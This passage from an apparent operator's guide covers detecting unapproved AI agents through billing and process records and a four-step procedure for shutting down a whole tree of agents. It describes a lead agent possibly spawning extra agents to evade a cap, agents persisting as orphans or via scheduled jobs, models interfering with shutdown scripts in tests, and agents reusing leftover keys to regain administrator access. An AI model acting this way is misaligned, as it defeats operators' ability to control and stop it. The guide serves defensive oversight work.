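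Real bills also vary from job to job, because the charge depends on how much text the agents process, not how long they work. Suppose the cost of each agent's work has a standard deviation of about $6 and varies independently of the others. For six agents, the standard deviation of the total is $6 × √6, or about $15. An extra $48 is more than three times that, so chance is a poor explanation. A single extra helper at $24 would be much harder to spot, since under a normal distribution about one ordinary job in twenty would run over by at least that much. If the agents' costs rise together, as when all six face a hard bug, the standard deviation rises to $36, and even an extra $48 is unremarkable. The bill is therefore a useful check for large growth, but detecting small growth requires counting the agents.

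Suppose the hourly charges in this example are $32, the price hasn't changed, and no other job used the account. The harness lists six sessions, but the server's process history lists two more agent programs, both started from the lead's shell at 09:05. This is good evidence of two unapproved agents. A test script run by the lead may have started them automatically, or the lead may have started them to get around the cap after it blocked a sixth helper. The lead's tool calls and the script should help show which happened. Whatever the reason, the owner should make sure the lead's shell can't start agents.

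If the owner had compared the meter with the register after the first hour, they would have found a difference of $8 while the two agents were still running.

### Stopping the whole tree

When a check finds unapproved agents during a job, the owner may need to stop them all. Stopping only the lead agent may leave the others running. On Linux, for example, a program normally keeps running after the program that started it ends, and the operating system assigns it a new parent. The register's parent field is then the best record of what started it.

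Ending the agents one by one can fail too. Suppose that each of 31 agents starts another every ten minutes. Together they add about three a minute, so an operator who ends two a minute falls further behind. The owner should work in this order:

1. **Revoke credentials.** Cancel the keys that the job uses to reach its AI model, and its access to files, cloud machines and other services. An agent can't choose its next action without a model, so this also halts unregistered agents that use the same keys. Some services accept a token until it expires, even after its owner has cancelled it, so the owner may have to block the token at the service as well.
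2. **Block new spawns.** Turn off the harness's spawning tool, the lead's shell, its permission to rent machines, and any scheduler that could start agents again. Ideally, the first two steps happen together.
3. **End every descendant.** Use the register to find the lead's children, their children and so on. If the owner put the whole job in one operating-system group before it began, the operating system can end everything in that group at once, including programs that the register missed.
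4. **Find the orphans.** Look for agents and scripts that have lost their parent, rented machines, scheduled jobs, and messages that could wake a finished agent. Then check the services' logs for attempts to use the cancelled credentials, since each attempt suggests that something is still running.

The first step won't stop everything. The two scripts that Ash left behind didn't need a model, so they would have kept running after Ash lost its key. An agent with access to somebody else's account could also carry on. If several jobs share a key, revoking it stops them all, which is another reason to give each job its own.

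Shavit and colleagues recommended that users be able to halt one kind of action, for example by withdrawing access to a bank account, as well as shut down the whole agent. They also wanted agents to have a fallback in case someone stops them partway through a task. The fallback for the payment repair is simple because the helpers only read, so they leave nothing half-finished, and the company can restore the last working version of any code the lead was editing. An agent that sends refunds would need a list of completed payments so that its replacement doesn't send them again.

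None of the four steps should depend on the agents' cooperation. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes sandboxed tests in which several models sometimes interfered with a shutdown script while they still had simple problems to solve. The instructions may have led some of them to prioritize finishing the problems. Even so, whoever stops a tree should be able to do it from outside the tree, using an account that no agent can reach.

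The owner should save copies of the logs and files before deleting anything, then keep checking for agents that are still running. OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work with the family of models behind the attack by 23 July 2026, but six days later it found another version still running with little traffic. Leftover files are also a risk. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. When cleaning up after a payment repair, the owner should therefore also replace any password that an unapproved agent could have read, even if that agent has ended.

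A company could rehearse the procedure by starting a small, harmless tree of agents with three generations, launching one of the agents from a shell, and giving another a scheduled job that writes the time to a file. Somebody who doesn't know how the tree was built then tries to stop it using only the register and the four steps. If the file is still changing an hour later, the procedure has missed the scheduled job.
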